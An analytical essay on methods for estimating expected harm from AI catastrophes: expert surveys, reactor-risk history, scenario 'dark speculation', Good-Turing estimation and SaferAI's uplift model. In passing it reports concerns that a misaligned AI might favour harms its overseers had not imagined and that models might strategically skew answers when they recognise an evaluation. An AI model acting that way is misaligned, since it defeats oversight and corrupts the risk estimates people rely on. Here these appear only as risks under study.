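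According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" the named risk by 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five severity levels. They had to use the highest level that applied, so the levels divide possible futures into classes that do not overlap, and it makes sense for the points for one risk to sum to 100. No similar rule connects the points for different risks.

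The experts answered once on the assumption that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, the top level of the scale. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
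| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Adding 18 figures of at least 10% gives at least 180%, which can't be a probability. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Without any assumption about overlap, that chance could be anywhere from 21.5%, the largest single figure, to 100%. Using the five exact figures in place of 10% raises the sum to about 220% and the result under independence to about 91%, but doesn't change that range.

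The 180% means that the expected number of listed risks that will cause a catastrophe by 2030 is at least 1.8. But one catastrophe could account for several of these risks, and the definitions make this likely. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can help to develop weapons, including when the harm comes from malicious people, and "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to develop weapons. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both".

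Other entries describe conditions earlier in the same chain of events. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a poorly tested model, regulators fail to intervene, and a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen that kills two million people. That event would fall under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization is even harder to count because it is a trend over years, and nobody could say how many instances to expect in a year.

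Saeri and colleagues are not quite consistent about what their taxonomy was meant to do. In the supplement, they write that its designers meant it to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, which mattered because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. In a footnote to the main text, they explain that its compilers put each risk from the literature under the single most relevant heading "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive". That rule is enough for filing documents, since each ends up in one place. But the definitions shown to the experts don't include it, so an expert on weapons and an expert on dangerous capabilities could both have had the same bioweapon in mind.

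Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the 18 figures as a high probability of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats the warning and gives the overlap between categories as one reason. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the paper, says there that it is "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe "across so many areas". The number of areas is weaker evidence than it sounds if several of them contain the same events. His comparison with nuclear power and aviation, where people would regard such risks as intolerable, is sounder because it doesn't depend on the number of areas. If the experts are right, a 21.5% chance within five years would be intolerable by itself.

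Even that lower limit is uncertain, because the limits apply to one consistent set of beliefs and a different group rated each risk. In the survey, 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. The 21.5% therefore comes from specialists in dangerous capabilities, and the other participants might have given a lower figure. The experts also gave estimates assuming that organisations and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the largest figure falls to 12%, and so does the lower limit. The plain sum is still above 150%, because every risk on the list keeps a chance of at least 5%.

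A later survey could easily narrow the range by asking experts how much the categories overlap. If they judged that half the probability of a weapons catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one of the two would be 21.5 + 21.0 − 10.5 = 32%, and the lower limit for the whole list would rise to that figure. It would be better still to ask directly for the probability of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030, because overlap between categories would not affect the answer.

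### Fine and coarse classes

Disjoint classes can be few and broad or many and narrow. Saeri and colleagues point out that their "Weapons and cyberattacks" class includes both states' autonomous weapons programmes and lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools. They accepted this breadth because a finer list would have meant more questions than people would answer over three rounds.

Broad classes have more data. The random error in a count of independent events is roughly the square root of the count, so an analyst with 100 recorded cyberattacks in one class knows their frequency to within about 10%. If the same attacks were split evenly among 25 classes, each class would have four attacks and an error of about 50%. At least 460 of SaferAI's 560 cells would be empty if the attacks were divided among them.

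Narrow classes are useful because their members are more alike, which matters most when AI changes how common each kind of attack is. Suppose that 90 of the 100 attacks were by lone attackers and cost $1 million each, while ten were by states and cost $100 million each. The total is $1,090 million, an average of $10.9 million per attack. Now suppose AI tools double the number of lone attacks but don't change the number of attacks by states. The true total rises by 8%, to $1,180 million. An analyst who puts all the attacks in a single class would multiply 190 attacks by the old average and report $2,071 million, a rise of 90%. If AI doubled the number of attacks by states instead, the analyst would report a rise of 10%, although harm had risen by 92%.

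Expert judgement involves a similar trade-off, which Murray and colleagues discuss for the steps within a scenario. Narrow questions are easier to answer because experts have fewer factors to weigh. But different experts may imagine different mechanisms for each small step, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent course of events. With a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, experts can draw on what they know of past results without listing every route. The list's wording and level of detail can also affect the probabilities experts give.

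An analyst can divide some classes more finely than others. If attacks by states and attacks by lone actors are disjoint subclasses that together make up one class, their frequencies and expected losses add up to those of the class. The analyst can therefore split a class when AI is likely to affect its members differently, and keep the others broad until there are enough data to divide them.

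## Finding the scenarios missing from the list

However an analyst divides the known scenarios, the sum leaves out any catastrophe that nobody thought to list. Those catastrophes make up the residual class. If the classes are disjoint, then

total expected harm = sum over the listed classes + expected harm from the residual class.

The last term can't be negative, so if the listed terms are right, their sum is a lower bound on the total. An analyst who overestimates them can end up above the true total despite the omissions.

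The scenarios missing from a list can add up to much more risk than those on it. In the late 1960s, American experts disagreed about how often a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. *The Origins of the Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the manufacturer General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion, while the consultant E. P. Epler put it at about one in 1,000. Epler had allowed for common causes, which disable every backup at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor in this way. If common causes explain the whole gap, the failures missing from General Electric's figure were about 400 billion times as likely as those it covered.

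### The reactor study and its critics

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. Nearly 60 experts worked on his *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975. They drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and trace what happens as each safety system works or fails. They also drew fault trees, which start with a failed system and trace back to the broken parts or human errors that could have caused the failure. With a failure rate for each part, they could calculate the probability of each sequence of failures and add the results.

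The commission expected the study to confirm that a meltdown had a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year. Rasmussen's early estimate, based on the failure of the reactor vessel, had been about the same. The 1974 draft gave one in 17,000, almost 60 times as high. Wellock explains that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, not from the large ruptures that designers had planned for.

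Reviewing the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted that no such analysis can be complete in a mathematical sense. They looked for omissions that would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one since the study came out, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members of the group concluded that unlisted sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

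One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. Simple arithmetic supports him. If the true meltdown rate had been one in 500 reactor-years, or 34 times the draft's figure, there would still have been a 37% chance of running reactors for 500 reactor-years without a meltdown. Experience could show that a technology wasn't very dangerous, but not that the list was nearly complete.

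Lewis and colleagues also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. Rasmussen's team had considered these scenarios and set them aside, so an estimate of total risk can omit a scenario that someone has already identified.

The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, because gaps in the list lowered them while giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident raised them. They were sure only that the error bounds were much too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. If so, the study had overestimated the risk despite the known gaps in its list. In January 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's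 executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island, two months later, involved weaknesses that the study had identified.

Analysts of AI risk are in a worse position than Rasmussen was. He had blueprints to work through, and his critics could check his work against hundreds of reactor-years of operation. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify most failures in advance. That assumption fits language models poorly because people use them in open-ended settings, their workings are opaque, and their errors can be hard to see.

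### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter and colleagues designed dark speculation for this problem. They sort catastrophic events into three sets: observed events, which have already happened; imagined events, which haven't happened but have been described in enough detail for others to estimate the losses; and unimagined events, which they label *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Total risk is the sum over all three sets.

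In the model, nobody forgets anything, so events can move only towards the observed set. An analyst who relies on history learns of an unimagined event when it happens. They are also prone to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that no event can be worse than the worst on record. Speculation is meant to move events into the imagined set before they do damage.

In each round, an agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes one detailed scenario and sends it to a separate community of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how probable the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. Meanwhile, they revise their estimates for any real catastrophes that have occurred. The agency then combines the figures into a new total and publishes it with the scenario.

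In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride. Carpenter and colleagues want such stories to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. A scenario can therefore be useful even if nobody can estimate its expected harm. In this one, the authorities might have detected the terrorist's request to the AI system, watched laboratories for the ingredients or warned passengers.

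### What an analyst misses by not speculating

The paper's main result compares an analyst who uses this process with one who does not. Let λ be the underwriters' estimate of the yearly frequency of an imagined class, and ξ their estimate of its mean loss. The speculating analyst adds λξ to the total. The other analyst has no formal process but still notices some of the risk, perhaps from the news or a conversation. If π is the share noticed, this analyst adds only πλξ. The shortfall is

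λξ − πλξ = (1 − π)λξ.

Suppose underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-assisted attack once in 50 years, at an average cost of $40 billion. Then λ = 0.02, ξ = $40 billion, and the expected loss is $800 million a year. An analyst who notices a quarter of this risk counts $200 million a year and misses $600 million. The analyst may be right about the cost of an attack, but in effect expects one once in 200 years instead of once in 50.

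With several classes, the shortfalls add up, and the largest shortfall need not come from the largest class. An analyst who notices 90% of a much-discussed risk with an expected harm of $1 billion a year misses $100 million a year. If the same analyst notices only 10% of an obscure risk with an expected harm of $300 million a year, they miss $270 million a year. This is a good argument for assigning scenario writers to neglected subjects.

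Carpenter and colleagues also let π rise over time, because people who never hold a formal exercise may still become better informed. The benefit of speculation is then greatest in the early rounds. All of these results assume that each class has a finite mean loss, but a heavy-tailed loss distribution may not have a finite mean.

### The terrorism insurance data call

The model for dark speculation is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which the US Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Through it, the government shares insurers' largest terrorism losses. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the terms for 2025. Federal payments could begin once the industry's losses for the year passed $200 million. Each insurer would first pay a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums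 in the eligible kinds of insurance. The government would then pay 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, with total payments by insurers and the government capped at $100 billion for the year.

Every year, the U.S. Department of the Treasury collects information from insurers in a "data call". Much of the form for larger insurers, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), is about what they already insure, such as property and payrolls in each of 26 metropolitan areas. In the form, the Treasury also describes an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the scenario has been new each year.

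The Atlanta car bomb was one of these scenarios. Besides the street corner and the amount of caesium, the Treasury specified 100 pounds of TNT and a light wind that carried the contamination about ten kilometres to the northeast. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and the medical costs of workers in the area. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane and explode it over data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this scenario and report that another modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, caused total losses of more than $240 billion, over twice the programme's cap.

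Their essay, published in August 2026, proposes a similar data call for AI. War games about AI already exist, including RAND's exercises on loss of control, but they don't regularly produce estimates of the total loss. Insurers have the staff and software to produce these estimates, and the Treasury can compel them to take part. More than 700 insurers seem to have participated in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a Lloyd's scenario exercise in 2023. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

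The obvious objection is that a bomb damages one part of one city, while an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others. Carpenter and colleagues accept this but reply that a pathogen or a cyberattack would cause many of the same kinds of loss whether or not AI was involved, and insurers already estimate those losses. They add that terrorism insurance looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001 and is now a thriving industry.

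However, their precedent covers only half of what dark speculation needs, because the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Eleven data calls are decent evidence that underwriters can estimate the cost of an event nobody has seen, but not that they can estimate its frequency, which is what the unspeculative analyst is supposed to get wrong. An AI data call could cover both, but the frequency estimates would be untested. The Treasury also writes only one scenario a year, so working through a set of unknown size would be slow.

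### Overpriced stories

The formula (1 − π)λξ measures the difference between the two analysts' estimates, not how far either is from the truth. In the example, the speculating analyst estimates $800 million a year and the other estimates $200 million. If the attack would happen once in 200 years instead of once in 50, the true figure is $200 million, and the analyst who never speculated is exactly right. Speculation brings the estimate closer to the truth only if the true figure is above $500 million, the midpoint of the two estimates.

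Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none, so long as it generates new scenarios. This is too strong as a claim about the accuracy of the total, because adding a scenario can increase the error if its expected harm is overestimated.

Inflated estimates are a real danger because detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous step has happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. Readers tend not to multiply the probabilities, and psychologists have often found that people rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The paper recommends "thick" scenarios, rich in causal detail, which are the kind most likely to cause this error. The paper does allow for mistakes in the estimated losses, but it assumes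 that they average out to zero, making the estimates noisier but not higher on average.

Carpenter and colleagues address overrating separately, calling it "hyperanxiety". They reply that in dark speculation, the people who invent a catastrophe have no say in its probability. Underwriters who did not write the story can treat it sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero. In the 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues add that this discipline would calm excessive fears about AI.

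Separation should reduce bias from the writers, who may grow attached to their own scenarios. It does less about the underwriters' own errors, because they read the same vivid text and have no claims data for an event that has never happened. The model assumes that underwriters become more sceptical as a scenario becomes more exaggerated, but the paper leaves open how they would do this. A trial could test it by having half of a group of underwriters price a detailed scenario and the other half price the broader class that contains it. If the detailed version received the higher frequency, separation would not have been enough.

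Overestimating a scenario's expected harm also doesn't matter for some uses. A government deciding where to place guards or sensors can learn from a scenario without believing the estimate. The error matters when the analyst adds the estimate to a total.

### What remains unimagined

The agency's estimate covers only observed and imagined events, however many rounds it runs. Carpenter and colleagues leave unimagined events out of their comparison because neither analyst can see them, which is fair for ranking two analysts. But estimating total expected harm requires at least a rough figure for those events.

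A longer list could make matters worse by looking complete. Carpenter and colleagues concede that analysts who speculate about missing scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is still missing, and experiments have found that people shown a shortened fault tree barely notice the missing branches. Scenario writers may also favour events that are dramatic, resemble familiar ones or fall within their own expertise. The paper suggests recruiting varied teams and auditing how they work, but says some scenarios will probably still be missed.

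Adding a scenario to the list could make events in the residual class of unimagined scenarios more frequent. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system might prefer harms that its overseers had not imagined, because nobody would be watching for them. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret. Terrorists could likewise use a published list to learn what the authorities expect.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

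Good-Turing estimation is a way to estimate how often something of an unseen kind will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. If N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

An invented log of 40 AI incidents contains 15 frauds, 11 data leaks, 6 cases of dangerous medical advice, 3 model thefts, and 5 incidents that are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 5/40, or 12.5%.

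We can see why this works by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether the other 39 include another of its kind. They do for every fraud and every leak, but not for the five single incidents. An analyst who had seen only the other 39 would therefore have been surprised in five cases out of 40. With so few single incidents, chance alone could easily move the estimate by five percentage points.

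The method assumes that every incident, including the next one, is an independent draw from the same unchanging mix. AI incidents probably violate this assumption. New models make new kinds of incident possible, so an estimate from the old log understates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. One software flaw can lead to dozens of similar attacks, which increase N without adding information about how many kinds exist. Attackers may also deliberately avoid familiar methods, so their attacks aren't random draws.

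The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the classes. If the analyst files the five single incidents under "other", no class appears exactly once and the estimate drops to zero, even though the incidents are the same.

The formula gives little help with catastrophes. With none on record it is 0/0, and after three catastrophes of three different kinds it would give a 100% probability that the next is of a new kind. An analyst who applies it to a log of small incidents instead has to assume that unfamiliar kinds are as common among catastrophes as among small incidents. Even then, the result estimates what share of events will be of unfamiliar kinds, not what share of the harm they will cause.

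Good-Turing estimation may be more useful for deciding when to stop speculating. Suppose ten teams, working separately, write ten scenarios each, and 30 of the 100 scenarios appear only once. The next scenario from a similar team then has about a 30% chance of being new. If that figure fell to 2%, the agency could conclude that further rounds with similar teams probably weren't worth the effort. Many dangers could still be missing from the list, though, since all ten teams might have the same blind spot.

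### Making room for a new class

When someone finds a missing class, the analyst has to give it a probability and adjust the others. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning from evidence, doesn't cover this case, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called "reverse Bayesianism". To make room for the new class, the analyst reduces the old classes' probabilities by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

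For example, an analyst thinks the next AI catastrophe has a 50% chance of being a grid failure, 30% a pathogen release and 20% a military escalation. A colleague then describes an AI-driven financial collapse, and the analyst gives it 10%. The other three become 45%, 27% and 18%, still in the ratio 5:3:2. The name fits because ordinary updating would reverse this change. If the analyst learned that the next catastrophe would not be financial, the figures would return to 50%, 30% and 20%.

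The rule doesn't determine how probable the new class is, so the analyst has to get the 10% another way. Keeping the ratios can also be a mistake. If the analyst discovers, while working out the financial scenario, that banks and power stations rely on the same cloud provider, grid failures become more likely relative to pathogen releases, and the 5:3 ratio is no longer right.

Percentages like these describe what kind of catastrophe comes next, but the sum of expected harm uses frequencies, which don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the three original classes had a combined frequency of 0.04 a year, grid failures accounted for 0.02. Adding financial collapse to the list should reduce that to 0.018 if the analyst had first estimated a total of 0.04 for all AI catastrophes and then divided it up. But if the 0.02 came from evidence about power grids, it should stay the same, and the expected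 number of catastrophes should rise to about 0.044 a year. The original classes keep the ratio 5:3:2 in both cases.

An analyst who has included a residual class from the start can avoid most of this. With 20% set aside for unlisted catastrophes, the original classes have 40%, 24% and 16%. The financial class can then take, say, 8% from the residual class, which falls to 12%, and the others don't change. But if workshops keep turning up large classes that everyone had missed, the analyst has reason to think the list was less complete than it seemed, and to raise the residual share again.

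The residual class also needs a mean loss, but nobody can estimate one for events that haven't been described. The analyst can instead calculate how large it would have to be to matter. In the earlier example, attacks on transport and power happened 0.09 times a year in total and cost $1.5 billion a year, or about $17 billion each. If 12.5% of all events belong to the residual class, residual events happen about 0.013 times a year. Lewis and colleagues counted an omission as significant if it would double the total. Residual events would do that if they cost about $117 billion each, seven times as much as the listed attacks. The analyst can publish the $1.5 billion a year for the listed classes alongside the $117 billion threshold, so that readers can judge whether an unlisted catastrophe might be that bad.

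## Estimating how often each class of event occurs

The sum needs a yearly frequency λ for every class. Evidence about AI systems usually comes in other units, such as harms per conversation or successes per attempted attack, and the choice of unit can change how dangerous a system looks. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare two definitions of the event. The chance that a particular interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it builds up across all users and days. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation puts their systems in a lower risk category, and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

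Suppose an AI model gives decisive help to a mass poisoning once in ten trillion conversations, and users hold a billion conversations a day with it, or 365 billion a year. Then λ = 365 billion / 10 trillion = 0.0365 per year, or about one poisoning every 27 years. If usage doubles, λ doubles, even though the model hasn't changed.

Murray and colleagues make a similar conversion for aviation. They cite a US rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, and they convert this to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. They divide a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes that the aircraft flies continuously. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours, but a fleet of 10,000 such airliners would take about 33 years.

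To estimate how often deliberate attacks occur, it makes more sense to count attackers and their attempts than conversations. Nearly all conversations are with people who would never poison anyone, so if a million schoolchildren started using the model for homework, the number of conversations would rise without any increase in poisoners.

### What quiet years rule out

Changing the unit doesn't help when the count is zero, as it is for most classes of AI catastrophe. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who bases probability on observed data, may assign zero probability to an event that has never happened. A company that takes this view has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

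A count of zero does set an upper limit on λ. If events arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(no events) = e^(−λT).

The 95% upper limit is the event rate λ at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events in a period of length T. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T.

If a class has had no events in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the limit is 3/4, so the record excludes only rates above 0.75 a year. A catastrophe that happens every two years on average would still have a 14% chance of not happening in four years. Excluding a rate of one per century would take 300 years without an event.

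Even this weak limit assumes that λ is constant. Suppose instead that λ doubles every year as attackers get better models. If it was r in the fourth year, it was r/2, r/4 and r/8 in the third, second and first years, so the expected number of events over the four years is 1.875r. The limit on r is then 3/1.875 = 1.6 a year, and the limit for the fifth year, which the analyst is trying to estimate, is 3.2. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on their frequency, but for most of that period would-be attackers had no capable AI model to help them.

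A Bayesian combines the quiet years with a prior, a belief about the event rate λ held before seeing the record. An analyst can express a prior simply as imaginary data. Suppose one analyst's prior is equivalent to having seen one event in 50 years, and another's to one event in two years. They start with estimates of 0.02 and 0.5 events a year. Adding four quiet years lengthens the records to 54 and six years, so the estimates become 0.0185 and 0.17. The first estimate has barely changed and the second has fallen by two-thirds, but they still differ by a factor of nine. Both still depend heavily on the prior, so analysts need a defensible way to choose one.

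### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI developed a method that estimates the frequency by combining smaller quantities, some of which have data. The first step is to choose a scenario using the grid of actors, targets and types of attack. In a hypothetical example, a criminal gang shuts down a regional power grid with malware and demands a ransom.

In the second step, the analyst breaks the scenario into factors:

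successful attacks per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Multiplying the expected number of successful attacks by a fourth factor, the damage per successful attack, gives the expected harm. Murray and colleagues separate actors from attempts because AI could increase the number of actors by tempting new people into crime, or the number of attempts by letting existing criminals work faster. They divide the chance of success into stages of an attack until an expert can estimate each stage.

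If an attack needs every stage to succeed, the analyst multiplies the stages' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst multiplies the routes' probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from one. For example, if gangs get into the network by deceiving an employee 20% of the time and through a software flaw 12.5% of the time, and the two routes succeed or fail independently, their chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 30%. Such models often include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, so every scenario omits a small residual class of unlisted routes.

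The third step is to estimate a baseline for each factor, which is its value when attackers make little or no use of AI. The analyst can draw on incident reports, case studies and historical rates. Scenarios in which an AI system escapes control have no such baseline, because they can't happen without AI.

In the fourth step, the analyst picks indicators of what a model can do. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because they are cheap and apply to many models. They want benchmarks that other researchers accept, that resemble the stage in question, and that current models haven't mastered, since models that all score near 100% on a test can't be compared with it. They rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five.

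In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift, or how much AI changes each factor. For each selected task, they assume it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for instance, the chance that a criminal group with full access to that model could write the necessary malware. These estimates link benchmark scores to probabilities, so the analyst can convert a new model's score into a probability without consulting the experts again. The link is weakest for a model that solves every task, because the benchmark can't measure how much more it can do.

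In the invented example, AI raises each factor by half:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 45% |
| Chance of spreading through it | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of reaching the grid's controls | 5% | 7.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Together, five of these increases multiply the frequency by 7.6, though none looks alarming on its own. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts had overestimated every factor by 50%, their estimate would be 7.6 times the true frequency.

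The sixth step is a simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. A computer draws a value for every factor from a distribution fitted to the experts' answers, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

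If the lowest estimate is 5 gangs, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 45, the mean is 15. An analyst who used only the most likely estimate would underestimate the expected number of attacks by a third.

Each draw takes all its values from a single expert. Suppose, for example, that one expert gives each of three stages a 10% chance of success and another gives each a 50% chance. The first expects 0.1% of attempts to succeed and the second expects 12.5%, so the average is 6.3%. If the computer picked an expert separately for each stage, the average would be only 2.7%, because few draws would use the second expert's 50% for all three stages.

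A more basic weakness of the multiplication is that it ignores how attackers and defenders react. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, they become more profitable and should attract more gangs, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this connection. A fixed set of factors also leaves out defenders' responses to early losses. Experts could account for these reactions if the analyst asked them directly for the number of successful attacks per year, but then nobody could tell whether two experts disagreed about the number of gangs or about the strength of the grid's defences. It seems best to ask for both the factors and the total. If the experts agree on the factors but not on the total, they probably disagree with the analyst's model, and averaging the factors would have hidden that disagreement.

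### Drawing numbers out of experts

Murray and colleagues question their experts using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method in which experts discuss their first estimates as a group before revising them. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two. For example, an expert might estimate that there are 10 gangs, with a range of 5 to 45 and 80% confidence. Another might give the same range with only 60% confidence, and the organisers can allow for the difference.

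The questions about range and confidence are there to reduce overconfidence, which can be severe. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that when people set ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside them 20 to 50% of the time. In one study they describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

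Training improves calibration a little. In another experiment, people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and then judged which of two causes of death was more common. When they gave odds of at least 50 to 1 that they were right, they were correct 83% of the time, but those odds imply at least 98%. SaferAI's experts also get calibration exercises, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, question their reasoning during the discussion. These precautions are sensible, but nobody can check how well calibrated the experts are about catastrophes that haven't happened.

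The procedure can also take an expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, and Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and the relevant field, such as biology or hacking. Participants at their workshop suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute. It is still unclear whether good general forecasters can judge how much a model helps with one stage of a cyberattack.

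### Language models as stand-in experts

Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models as estimators. They give a model five invented professional profiles, such as a "Red Team Operator" who tests companies' defences by attacking them. In each role, the model analyses what an AI system able to solve the benchmark task could do, sets a plausible range, checks for over- or underconfidence, and compares its estimate with real-world experience. The analyst then averages the five estimates.

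The results were reasonably coherent. Estimated risk rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and changed in the expected direction when attackers became more skilled or defences stronger. When Murray and colleagues supplied scores from two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, the estimates of uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The model's answers closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts.

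Coherent estimates can still be wrong, and the match with one human group means less if the other group disagreed. The five profiles are also weaker evidence than five people because they all draw on the same training data. A mistake in that data can appear in every answer, and averaging won't remove it.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the method is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one it assesses. This could bias the estimates even without any intent to deceive. A model that has learned from outdated text to rate language models as poor hackers would underestimate the risk from its successors. They also consider a more troubling possibility, that models which recognise an evaluation might skew their answers strategically. They don't think this rules the method out, given how scarce human experts are, but they want human oversight and outside checks.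 An analyst could use estimators from several developers and mix in questions with known answers. That would expose ordinary errors, but a deliberately misleading model could still answer the known questions honestly.

### How the list of classes changes the answers

The list of classes people are shown can change anyone's estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which college students looked at a fault tree showing why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of those six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch shown.

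Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "other". Those who saw a shortened tree should have assigned it that 7.8% plus the shares of the missing branches. The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics, who assigned 6.0% to "other" on the full tree.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" should be | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
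| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest a somewhat larger difference. When the same three branches were missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of those branches' share to "other" and the students moved 16%, though the group of mechanics was so small that this difference could be due to chance. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list of AI catastrophes could therefore lower the estimates for both the residual class and the total.

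A related bias affects the listed classes too. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that judged probabilities are biased towards equal shares for whatever categories the analyst has specified. They suspect that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives each of K categories a probability of 1/K, and then adjust it too little. In earlier work, Fox and Rottenstreich varied the number of categories a question suggested by changing only its wording. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the week's highest temperature will fall on Sunday suggests seven, one for each day.

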